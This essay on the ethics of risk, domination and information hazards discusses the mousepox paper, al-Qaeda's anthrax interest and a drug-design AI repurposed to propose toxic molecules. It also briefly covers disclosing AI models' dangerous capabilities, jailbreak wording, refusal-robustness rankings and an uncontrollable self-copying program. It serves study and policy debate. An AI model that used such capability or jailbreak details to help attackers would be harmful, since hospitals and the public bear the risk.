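The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that being at risk is itself a harm. In her example, passengers fly in a defective aeroplane and land safely, but would have preferred a sound one. Finkelstein holds that frustrating a preference like this makes a person worse off, so the passengers were worse off during the flight, and the safe landing doesn't undo that. Similarly, the patients would be worse off if the laboratory's system made an attack on their hospital more likely and they would have preferred it not to, even if they felt nothing.

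John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, compares a risk to a hidden trap. If someone sets one on a path near your house, you lose a safe option even if you never walk that way. Oberdiek draws on Joseph Raz's idea that people live autonomously only if they have enough acceptable options, and concludes that a risk can harm people by taking some of those options away. If the laboratory's system made treatment at the hospital unsafe, the patients had one fewer safe option than they thought.

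Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that Oberdiek's account misdescribes the worst cases. When a bullet passes close to someone's head, Oberdiek can say that the victim lost the option of stepping safely to the left. Placani replies that the victim would instead complain that somebody had tried to kill them. A gunman who fires at a person in a coma and misses takes away no options, but he has still treated that person as a target.

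Placani therefore bases the harm on moral status. She argues that people have an interest in being treated as equals whose lives matter, and that an attacker damages that interest as soon as the attack begins. In one of her examples, a woman aims at her mother from a distance but can't shoot because a car blocks her view. Placani says the mother is already worse off.

This explains attempted murder much better than the loss of a safe place to step does, but it doesn't cover the patients. Placani defends her claim only for risks imposed deliberately, without consent and with the aim of causing harm, and the laboratory had no such aim. She thinks reckless or negligent risks may also damage a person's dignity, but leaves open which ones do.

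### Whether a mere chance can harm anyone

Bowen's objection to Finkelstein begins with the claim that people usually want to avoid defective aeroplanes because they don't want to crash, so their desire for a sound aeroplane depends on their desire to arrive alive. Satisfying a dependent desire does a person no good by itself. If Dan wants it to snow so that he can ski, and it snows but he doesn't go, the snow hasn't made his life better. By the same reasoning, frustrating the passengers' desire for a sound aeroplane did them no harm, because they arrived alive.

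Bowen allows that a few people may dislike being at risk in itself. On Finkelstein's account, the flight harmed such a person but not the passenger in the next seat who only wanted to survive. This is an odd result, since the airline seems to have treated both equally badly. A baby on the same flight had no preferences about aircraft maintenance, but the airline had no more right to endanger the baby than to endanger anyone else.

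Few philosophers accept the preference account, but *Undesirably risky affairs* (Zhou 2024) defends it, including against the objection that being at risk is not itself a harm. A defender might say that people often value safety as well as survival. Someone who pays more for a car with better brakes may be glad of them on every journey, even when they make no difference. This is plausible for some people, but it leaves out the baby, so it can't be the general explanation of why risk matters.

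The size of the passengers' risk is also unclear. Suppose that the crash rate is one in 1,000 for flights with this defect, one in 5,000 for flights with the defect in good weather, and one in a million for all the airline's flights. If the weather was good, this flight belonged to all three groups, which philosophers call reference classes. A passenger who wanted a risk below one in 2,000 got what she wanted if we use the second or third group, but not if we use the first. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't help, because it contains only this flight, which landed safely, so its crash rate is zero. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry and others have used this problem to argue against the idea that a risk is a harm. An ordinary harm, such as a broken leg, doesn't depend on which group of people we compare the injured person with.

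Rowe argues that a risk can't set back anyone's interests, whether it is subjective (a matter of what somebody believes) or objective (a fact about the world). In his example of a subjective risk, Beth puts what she thinks is a live round into one of six chambers, aims at Adam and pulls the trigger. The round is actually a blank. Beth believes she has a one-in-six chance of killing him, but the real chance is zero, and her belief doesn't affect Adam's interests. Parr and Slavny (2019), who criticise both the harm account and the autonomy account in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, likewise say that many pure risks exist only in the risk-taker's mind.

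Rowe's example of objective risk is a lottery machine with twenty balls, connected to a gun that shoots Adam if ball 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before Beth switches the machine on, and the matter is settled once a ball comes out. Rowe then adds a perfect predictor, who knows that ball 13 won't come out. A guardian who cared only about Adam and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, so Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do Adam no harm.

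In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that this example contains no risk. He takes an objective probability to be what an ideal reasoner would believe given all the relevant information anyone could have. If someone could perfectly predict the draw, the probability of ball 13 was zero all along. If nobody could, Adam did face a risk, and his guardian might reasonably have paid to remove it. Stefánsson compares such risks to temperature. It can be too hot to run safely even if no one has checked a thermometer, and Beth's safety can depend on a heart condition she never discovers.

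The reply succeeds against this example. It also shows why hindsight doesn't settle the patients' case, since learning in December that nobody misused the system doesn't tell us what an ideal reasoner could have known in January. But the reply makes pure risks very hard to identify, because we would need to know how much anyone could possibly have predicted about the laboratory's staff and every potential thief. Even if we knew that, the reply would show only that a risk can be an objective fact about the patients, and Bowen's objection to treating that fact as a harm would remain.

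Bowen also argues against every account that treats risk as a harm. Suppose two people receive identical electric shocks, each counting as 100 units of harm. The first had a 50% chance of receiving the shock and the second a 25% chance. If the risks count as a further 50 and 25 units, the first person has suffered 150 units of harm and the second 125. That can't be right, because both received the same shock.

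Finkelstein and Placani try to avoid this by saying that the final harm absorbs the risk, so both people suffer 100. But then, compared with being at risk and escaping, the shock made the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, so the same shock does different amounts of harm. Defenders also have to explain why the harm of being at risk lasts only if nothing happens. It would be simpler to say that the patients suffered no harm during the year, and to ask whether the laboratory wronged them in some other way.

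### A right not to be easily harmed

Bowen explains the roulette case without appealing to harm. The woman could easily have killed her housemate, and people may have a right not to be put in that position by others. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a slight breeze would have blown the second off.

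On this view, the patients' complaint depends on how small a change would have led to harm. Suppose the laboratory kept its system in a locked room on a computer with no network connection, and two people had to be present to start it. An attack on the hospital would then have required several unlikely failures at once. If an engineer instead carried a copy home on a laptop every evening, losing the laptop once might have been enough. Neither arrangement led to harm, but the patients have a much stronger complaint about the second.

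This view seems closer to ordinary judgement than the harm accounts. It explains why babies and people in comas have a complaint, and it doesn't imply that two people with the same injury suffered different amounts of harm. Rowe also accepts that someone can impose a risk wrongfully without causing harm, although he thinks the wrong is less serious than it would be if the risk were a harm.

The word "easily" is ambiguous. A losing lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance could easily have won in the sense that only a few balls had to fall differently, but not in the sense that it was likely to win. If many people might steal a capability but each has only a tiny chance of success, it is unclear whether the patients were like the ball on the cone. Bowen's account needs a way to decide which possibilities count as close, and probability alone may not provide one.

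### The kindly master

Republican political philosophers object to power itself. They take their name from a tradition that *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) associates with ancient Rome, early modern Italy, Holland and England, and the revolutions of the eighteenth century. Philip Pettit is its best-known living defender, and his standard example is an enslaved man whose kindly master lets him go where he likes and do what he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, the man is free for as long as this lasts.

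Republican philosophers say that a man whose master lets him do what he likes still isn't free, because the master could withdraw his permission tomorrow and the man could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination, because the master has a power to interfere in the man's choices that the man doesn't control.

Domination also tends to affect how people behave. An enslaved man may watch his master's moods, flatter him and avoid saying anything that might annoy him. But republicans don't base their argument on these effects, since a man who trusted his master completely and never thought about the master's power would still live as he does only because his master allows it.

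*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) applies the idea to risk. In one of its examples, residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked self-driving cars in 2018 because they feared for their safety. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother told the *New York Times*, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and residents had no formal say in whether the tests went ahead.

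According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, a person who imposes a risk dominates others if he can do so whenever he pleases, without a significant penalty, and they would find it hard to avoid him. All of this comes in degrees. A swimming coach who pushes a pupil a little too hard has some power over her, but she can find another coach. The residents of Chandler would have had to move house or stay off their own streets to avoid the risk.

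The cars were already on the road, so Chandler isn't a case of an unused capability. But Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the power to impose a risk is enough for domination, whether or not anyone exercises it, so their argument extends to the patients. The laboratory could have broken into the hospital's records, and the patients had no way to forbid this or even to learn that it was possible. The laboratory dominated them if it would have gone unpunished, but the prospect of prosecution would have reduced or removed that domination.

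The domination view has trouble with everyday risks. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park exposes strangers to a slight danger without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that this may count a little against throwing frisbees, but that the benefits often outweigh it. They also accept that domination doesn't naturally explain what is wrong with endangering a baby or a sleeping dog, and suggest that other moral principles do.

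### When everyone is armed

Andreas Schmidt's 2018 article on gun control, *Domination without Inequality?*, argues that giving everybody the same power would not solve the problem of one-sided power. In its Wild West example, everyone carries a gun and no sheriff can protect anyone, so each person can kill any of the others. Schmidt thinks that they all dominate one another. Your gun may discourage a neighbour from shooting you, but if he draws first, your life still depends on his decision.

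Maheshwari and Nyholm similarly describe two drunk drivers of equal status who each endanger the other's life. But *Does domination require unequal power?* (MacRae 2024) defends the older view that domination requires an imbalance of power. Two prominent theorists have recently abandoned this requirement on the grounds that equals can also depend on each other's uncontrolled wills, and MacRae argues that they were mistaken.

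MacRae can accept that the armed town is a terrible place to live. But the disagreement matters in practice, because whether spreading a capability reduces domination depends on which view is right. Suppose one resident of a town of 1,000 owns the only gun and so dominates the other 999. If everyone gets an equally good gun, MacRae's requirement implies that the domination has ended. On Schmidt's view, each resident now dominates 999 others, so the number of cases of domination rises from 999 to 999,000.

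Schmidt's view is more convincing when the first person to attack is likely to win than when everyone can reliably defend themselves. If the first attacker is likely to win, the victim's equal power comes too late. But a neighbour who knows that his attack will fail, or that the others will punish him, doesn't have the kindly master's freedom to do as he pleases. Equal power may therefore provide a check in some cases, but it would not when a capability is much better for attack than for defence.

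### The mugger and the gentle giant

Dorothea Gädeke asks whether a mugger dominates his victims. If the power to interfere with someone is enough to dominate them, then a man with a pistol in a park dominates everyone he could shoot, including people he lets walk past. A strong stranger on a quiet street would also dominate the people he meets. Domination would then be so common that it is hard to see why the enslaved man's situation is special.

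Gädeke answers by distinguishing domination from opportunistic power. The mugger happens to have a weapon and an empty path, whereas the master is backed by laws that recognise his ownership and officials who will bring the enslaved man back if he runs away. On her view, the laboratory wouldn't dominate the patients merely by building a dangerous tool, but it might if the law allowed certain organisations to keep such tools and left the public with no way to challenge them.

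Maheshwari and Nyholm treat a gunman's power as a temporary form of domination. Gädeke's distinction between power that society supports and power that it doesn't seems useful, but it shouldn't reassure a hospital's patients much, because an opportunist who could shut the hospital down is dangerous either way.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that power matters only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. They agree that an enslaved man is usually unfree, because his master's kindness probably depends on his good behaviour. He can't both speak his mind and keep his master's favour. Kramer also imagines a gentle giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could easily rule them but prefers to live alone in the hills. If there is practically no chance that the giant will interfere, Kramer sees no reason to call the neighbours unfree.

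Pettit objects that if freedom depends on the probability of interference, the enslaved man could make himself freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer can reply that a man who has to keep flattering has lost the option of stopping. That is a good reply, so the main remaining disagreement is about the giant. Republicans have to say that he dominates neighbours he will never bother, which many readers will find hard to believe. But the neighbours might still reasonably want a law that applied to him, since they would need to know his character extremely well to be sure he would never change.

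In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery. In his view, the enslaved man's complaint is that another person is his superior. He also argues that relations of inferiority hold between individual people who deal with one another or belong to the same society. Pettit replies to the suggestion that republicans should give up non-domination for an ideal of non-subordination.

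Kolodny's view makes it easier to explain why a hermit with a powerful weapon isn't everybody's master. But it is unclear whether a patient can be the inferior of a laboratory, since it is an organisation and may never have dealt with her. Her complaint might have to be against the people who run the laboratory, and would then depend both on what their system could do and on whether their position gave them superior standing over people like her.

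### Checked, unchecked and uncontrolled

These views disagree most clearly about how a capability is controlled. In each of the following three cases, a laboratory's system causes no harm. In the first, a regulator that answers to courts and an elected parliament can inspect the laboratory, forbid any use of the system and order its destruction. In the second, the laboratory decides everything alone and faces no penalty. In the third, the system has become a program that copies itself between computers, and nobody can direct or stop it.

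| View | Strong outside checks | No checks | Nobody controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein: unwanted risk is a harm | Harm only from the risk that remains | Harm if there was a risk, greater if the risk was greater | The same |
| Oberdiek: risk removes safe options | Harm only if an option is still unsafe | Harm if people lost a safe option they needed | The same |
| Placani: aiming at people damages their dignity | No such harm unless somebody aims to hurt them | The same | No such harm from the program itself |
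| Rowe: risk is never shown to be a harm | No harm, and a wrong only if someone imposed a risk culpably | The same | The same |
| Bowen: people have a right not to be easily harmed | No wrong if harm would have taken several unlikely failures | A wrong if a small slip or change of mind could have led to harm | A wrong by whoever released it, if harm was close |
| Pettit: uncontrolled power dominates | No domination if the people exposed share control of the checks | Domination, however kind the holder | No domination by the program, which has no will |
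| Gädeke: domination needs social backing | None if the checks remove that backing | Domination only if laws or customs support the holder's power | None by the program |
| Carter and Kramer: probability determines freedom | Little loss if interference is very unlikely | Little loss if interference is very unlikely | The same |
| Kolodny: the wrong is subordination | None if nobody has superior standing | A complaint if the holder stands above others | Nobody is anyone's superior through it |

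Finkelstein, Carter and Kramer think outside checks matter only because they make harm or interference less likely, so a good lock would do as well as a good regulator. Republicans disagree, because the laboratory has the key to its own lock. They would also object to a secret government agency that inspected the laboratory for its own purposes, since the patients would then depend on the agency's goodwill. Thomas Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible, because a large enough group could always take control of whatever body protects people from the powerful. Republicans can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that a group that would have to organise millions of people threatens freedom much less than a master who only has to change his mind.

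The uncontrolled program is the hardest case for republicans. If the laboratory dominates the patients while it holds the program, it could end that domination by losing control of the program, which would put the patients in much more danger. Republicans can reply that the laboratory dominated the patients when it let the program loose without asking them. But they can't say this if the program escaped by pure bad luck or its makers died long ago. Domination therefore can't be the only reason to care about dangerous capabilities, and Maheshwari and Nyholm don't claim that it is.

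The best case for a complaint about the laboratory's uneventful year combines Bowen's concern about how easily harm could have happened with Pettit's concern about who could have prevented it. The patients have little to object to if the system was secure and someone answerable to them could have shut it down, but more if their safety depended on the security of one engineer's laptop or on the laboratory's continued goodwill. Even then, there is no injury to compensate, and Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that people may remain dominated after receiving money. A better remedy would let the patients, or someone acting for them, find out about the next such system and challenge the decision to keep it.

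## Information hazards: when describing a danger adds to it

If the laboratory tells the hospital's patients about its next flaw-finding system so that they can object, criminals will probably hear about it too. Patients will learn that their records may be exposed, but criminals will also learn that a machine can find the flaws, and some may try to build one, buy one or steal the laboratory's.

Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), eight years before he published the vulnerable world hypothesis. He defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He leaves out false information because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. In a guide to the term, the research group Convergence Analysis points out that a hazard is only a risk, so a paper on a dangerous-looking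 technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group also advises against applying the label to a whole field, such as biology. If people use it without a specific reason to expect harm, it will fit almost anything.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom lists about thirty kinds of information hazard, and those that matter most for dangerous capabilities include data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Showing that something works can also help others develop it, because they then know it is possible.

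An attention hazard arises when someone points to a possibility that was already public. Bostrom says there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for a good one. Suppose a group has a list of 100 methods, only one of which would work, and each takes a month to try. Trying them in random order would take about 50 months on average. If a government's warnings show that the working method is one of five, the average falls to three months, even though the government has revealed nothing that wasn't already in a library.

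Bostrom says less about template hazards, which come from examples that others can copy. He mentions bad role models, as well as processes and ways of organising that a rival can imitate. A terrorist attack could be a template if other groups can learn from it whom to recruit and what to prepare.

### What a warning gives away

A publication about a capability can reveal that it is possible, that it is worth trying, how to do it, and who can do it. Revealing that it is possible creates roughly what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and revealing that it is worth trying creates an attention hazard. Data and templates mostly show how to do it. Bostrom's list of hazards has no obvious category for revealing who can do it, but this also matters because an attacker can hire, rob or copy those people.

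The laboratory could announce that a machine can find dangerous flaws in hospital software but keep its method secret. It could also ask a government agency to make the announcement, so that nobody learns which laboratory has the machine. But hospitals will have no reason to act unless they are told that this is possible and could do serious damage. Most warnings likewise have to reveal that something is possible and important, even if they leave out the method and the names.

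Whether such a warning does more harm than good depends on how attackers and defenders use it. In the many-holders formula, it may raise q, the chance that someone tries, and it should lower s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If q rises by half, s has to fall by more than a third for the risk to go down. Timing also matters, because if criminals respond within a month and hospitals take a year, the risk will rise before it falls.

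The risk of publicising an idea also depends on who the attackers are. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that if there are only a few, highly sophisticated attackers, people can share easily discovered ideas widely, because those attackers probably know them already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising even an easily discovered idea can be risky, since many of them would never have thought of it. When a project requires several pieces of information, Lewis and colleagues consider the hardest one to discover the most dangerous to publish.

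### Al-Zawahiri's email

After American-led forces entered Afghanistan in late 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included an email about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had sent to Atif on 15 April 1999. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them," al-Zawahiri wrote, as quoted in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009). He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could easily make such weapons from readily available materials.

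Al-Zawahiri didn't say which warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest a television appearance in November 1997 by the US defence secretary, William Cohen, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Cohen was greatly exaggerating. He told viewers that such an attack was possible and would be devastating, but not how to carry one out. Al-Zawahiri looked for methods in books and medical journals. He also told Atif that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, so knowing who had the skills mattered to him at least as much as knowing the method.

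The email doesn't show that American warnings started al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. The organisation already had a committee for such weapons when it took formal shape in the early 1990s, and Harmouch (2026) attributes its later work on them to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated the interest to Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo in 1995, which would make that attack a template hazard. These accounts could all be true, since a group that already wanted such weapons may have learned from its enemies which kind to try. The email is good evidence for this narrower claim, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to make it up.

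Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist couldn't obtain a strain that causes disease, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, who had only a bachelor's degree, was working in Kandahar when the invasion ended the project there. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first thought, but there is no public evidence that it produced a usable weapon. The enemy's claim that such weapons were easy to make seems to have been wrong. That claim may have been what attracted al-Zawahiri most, though it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information.

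Even banning a weapon can make others more interested in it. Lewis and colleagues cite the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which governments renounced biological warfare. Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War.

### An unexpected result in mice

In the late 1990s two Australian scientists, the virologist Ron Jackson and the immunologist Ian Ramshaw, were trying to make mice infertile with a genetically altered form of mousepox, a virus that doesn't harm people. Each mouse plague cost Australian grain farmers about $75 million. In January 1998 the two scientists gave a new version of the virus to ten mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, and by the end of the month all ten had died. By November they knew it also killed 60% of vaccinated mice. *Designer Bugs* (Cohen 2002) reports that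 Ramshaw's reaction was "What have we created here?"

Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, which vaccination has eliminated everywhere outside two laboratories. If a similar change worked in smallpox, an attacker might be able to defeat the vaccine. Jackson and Ramshaw weren't sure whether to publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, they consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the work, and the Australian government didn't object. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. Jackson pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. Lewis and colleagues say the government's reasoning was largely that another team might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. The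 warning was meant for well-intentioned scientists, who needed to know roughly what to avoid.

Unlike Cohen's television appearance, a scientific paper is supposed to explain how its authors got their result. Müllbacher and Lobigs (2001) argued in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* that other scientists could have predicted this result. If so, skilled virologists learned less from the original paper than the headlines implied. But it may still have helped less skilled people, who couldn't have predicted the result. Newspapers also told a much larger audience, few of whom would have read a virology journal, that the result was something to fear.

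The benefits are easier to find than the harm. CIDRAP's *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* (2003) reports that a team in St Louis built on the Australian work by altering mousepox in a similar way, and found two combinations of treatments that protected mice. According to *Dual-use decision making*, policymakers became aware in 2001 of research that people could use for good or ill, and its account begins with the mousepox paper. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist who had warned about engineered diseases for years, told Cohen that the Australians had on balance done people a service.

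There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to use the result as a weapon. This is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker would also need smallpox, which is extremely hard to get. Lewis and colleagues think the hazard was serious, since the worst outcome would threaten civilisation and the paper supplied a large part of the knowledge needed to cause it. They say "raising the alarm" may therefore have to be a stronger reason to publish in this case than in others. That seems right, though the treatments found in St Louis make the alarm look more useful than it did in 2001.

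### Toxic molecules from a drug-design program

In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference about how drug-discovery AI might be misused. The company normally uses its program, MegaSyn, to propose medicines and avoid toxic side effects. For the talk, its scientists used it to look for toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that MegaSyn proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the program rated as more toxic than VX.

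Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the experiment in a short 2022 commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They included a chart of predicted toxicity and the structure of VX, which chemists had known for decades, but didn't publish the list of new molecules. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, who ran the experiment, had wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow the list down or test any of the molecules, which limited how much dangerous information there was to withhold. The team later briefed the White House's science office.

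The commentary therefore left out the most specific data, but it revealed that the search was possible, quick and cheap. It also revealed the general approach, which might be most of what a trained chemist would need to repeat the search. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) says that practically everyone in the field already knew this. He thinks the practical danger is very low because an attacker also has to manufacture the substance, and it has to survive storage and use. He adds that existing nerve agents are lethal enough that hardly anyone needs a new one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice.

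If these critics are right, the commentary was neither very dangerous nor a very good warning. Specialists learned little from it, and everyone else learned that a computer had invented 40,000 poisons, most of which may be useless. Von Csefalvay worries that headlines like this will lead to rules that obstruct honest chemists without stopping anyone else. He accepts that a few kinds of new chemical weapon would interest an attacker, but says the models of 2022 couldn't help with those. Current models would need a new assessment.

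### Warning about something nobody can build yet

Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and resist the viruses and other enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They published a long technical report at the same time. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and they thought this would take at least another decade. They recommended that scientists not try, and that funders not pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

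The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had no working recipe to withhold, although assessing how close anyone was to making one meant discussing some of the obstacles. The idea wasn't new, as *Wired* magazine had described both its promise and its danger in 2010. The warning was mainly for fellow scientists, because a well-meaning researcher was the person most likely to make a mirror bacterium. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs, Szilard can't persuade physicists to stop without telling them the secret. The scientists warning about mirror bacteria also had to explain the danger to be persuasive, but they could do so because nobody who read the warning would be able to act on it for years.

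Some scientists have listened. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. It is much harder to know whether the warning has also given someone a terrible idea, because terrorists usually keep their projects secret. We know about al-Zawahiri's reaction only because a reporter happened to buy a computer that held a record of it. The lack of known harm from the other three publications is therefore weaker evidence of their safety than it looks.

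### Reporting what an AI model can do

A company that finds a dangerous ability in an AI model has less time than the scientists who warned about mirror life, because the ability already exists. If the company reports it, regulators can demand safeguards and hospitals can prepare, but attackers also learn which model to use. A biologist who hears that something is possible still has to work out how to do it, whereas an attacker who knows which model has the ability can ask it for help if the model is on sale or anyone can download its weights.

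Anthropic's June 2026 report on Mythos 5 stated publicly that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. This gave thieves a reason to want that version, though they could probably have guessed its value. Comparisons between models are more awkward. Jin and colleagues measured how reliably twelve models refused hazardous requests under pressure. Customers and regulators can use such a ranking to put pressure on the worst companies, but if it names the models, an attacker can use it to choose where to start. Even a reassuring result can help the wrong person. If a study explains exactly where novices got stuck, the next novice can learn which steps need expert help.

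Recent rules let companies withhold some information but don't specify which findings are too dangerous to publish. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice send full reports to the EU's AI Office. If they also publish a summary, they can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. California's SB 53 allows a company to black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the complete version for five years. By contrast, STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that researchers proposed in August 2025, is meant to help outsiders judge whether a company has published enough detail to show that its tests were rigorous.

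A company could satisfy most of both demands by deciding separately about possibility, importance, method and identity. It could publish how capable the model is, how it compares with existing tools, how uncertain the result is and who outside the company checked it. It could leave out the wording that got past the safeguards, the model's hazardous answers, and the difficult step that the model made easier. That step is probably the hardest one, which Lewis and colleagues would be most reluctant to publish. The company would give the regulator everything. Similarly, the laboratory could report that its system finds forty flaws a week, and send details of the flaws only to the people who can repair them.

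Silence about a dangerous capability works better before a model's release than after it. Attackers can't test a model they can't reach, so the company's silence keeps information from them. Once they can use the model, they can find out for themselves what it does, perhaps within days. Silence then mostly keeps the information from the hospital, which has neither the time nor the staff to test every new model.

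### Claims that outsiders can't check

Anyone who says a finding is too dangerous to publish is asking others to trust a judgment that may be wrong. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and said that existing antitoxins didn't work against it. A journal let them publish without the toxin's genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues point out that this severely limited how many teams could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than first claimed and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the secrecy had probably prolonged a false alarm.

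But those laboratories discovered the mistake by examining samples privately, without anyone first having to publish the sequence. The case therefore supports letting independent experts see the evidence more than it supports publishing everything. Someone would still have to choose the experts, and a scientist who does so alone can easily hold back competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives", which the microbiologist Paul Keim called unethical when he commented on the affair.

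A claim of danger can also be good publicity, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling investors that the model is very good. Arguing about whether to suppress information also draws attention to it, as happened with the H5N1 bird flu papers. Lewis and colleagues warn that attackers learn from a public outcry which methods experts fear most. Bostrom's example of suppression backfiring is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

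Secrecy can also protect the people who impose it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders often owe their status to the secrets they know, and so unsurprisingly see publication as a threat to national security. An AI company could similarly describe an embarrassing test result as an information hazard. SB 53 requires companies to explain each omission, but this helps only if someone with the power to object also reads the complete version.

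Defenders have the strongest complaint about secrecy, because a hospital can't prepare for an attack nobody will describe, and a scientist won't know to avoid an experiment if its danger is kept secret. Whether their need for the information outweighs the risk of informing an attacker depends on how much the attacker already knows and how much the defenders can do. Warning hospitals about flaws they can repair this week is easier to justify than warning the public about a disease that has no treatment.

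Bostrom catalogues the harms information can do, but he says he hasn't weighed them against the benefits, and he doesn't conclude that people should generally suppress dangerous information. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge and society may still spend too little on finding things out. When some response is necessary, it can be milder than censorship, such as putting less money into a particular line of research. He describes two general policies, being more selective about which knowledge to promote and keeping an unwavering commitment to free inquiry, and doesn't choose between them. He suggests that the best argument for free inquiry may itself involve an information hazard, because people who see others excused for concealing the truth whenever it seems convenient may become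 less honest themselves.

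## Security through obscurity: when secrecy protects and when it fails

Concealing a danger has drawbacks even when it works, and many software engineers think it rarely works. Their slogan is "no security through obscurity", where "security through obscurity" means keeping a system safe by hiding how it works or where it is weak. If the slogan held for every dangerous capability, a laboratory that kept quiet about its flaw-finding system would lose the benefits of openness and gain nothing. But the slogan grew out of a narrower rule about secret codes, and people often use it to make two other claims that need separate evidence.

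### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The key is a small piece of secret information, such as a random number, that people use to scramble and unscramble messages.

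The rule is practical because an army may give the same cipher machine to thousands of soldiers, and sooner or later the enemy will capture one or bribe a clerk for the manual. If security depends on the design, the army then has to invent a new one and replace every machine. If it depends only on the key, the army can choose a new key that afternoon. The principle therefore favours secrets that are few and easy to replace. The key must still stay secret, since a cipher protects nothing once the enemy has it. A government can also follow the principle while keeping its cipher designs secret as an extra obstacle.

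Kerckhoffs was advising people who design systems. Under his rule, the maker of the hospital's software shouldn't build a login page that is safe only while nobody understands it. The rule doesn't cover whether someone who has just found a flaw in that page should announce it. The flaw is more like a secret design than a key, because every hospital that uses the software shares it and none of them can change it quickly. The hospitals shouldn't count on the flaw staying secret, but until the maker repairs it, secrecy may be most of the protection they have.

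The prediction that attackers will discover a secret design is separate from Kerckhoffs's rule. Whether they discover it depends on how many people are looking, how skilled they are and how long they have. The rule would be sensible even if attackers discovered only one secret design in ten, because a designer can usually avoid the risk with little effort.

Another argument for publication is that it makes defenders act. It often does, since a company may ignore a private report for a year and then repair the flaw within a week of reading about it in a newspaper. But if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, publication creates the danger that it then pushes the company to remove. Publication also can't make anyone repair a flaw that nobody knows how to repair.

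### The dispute over disclosure

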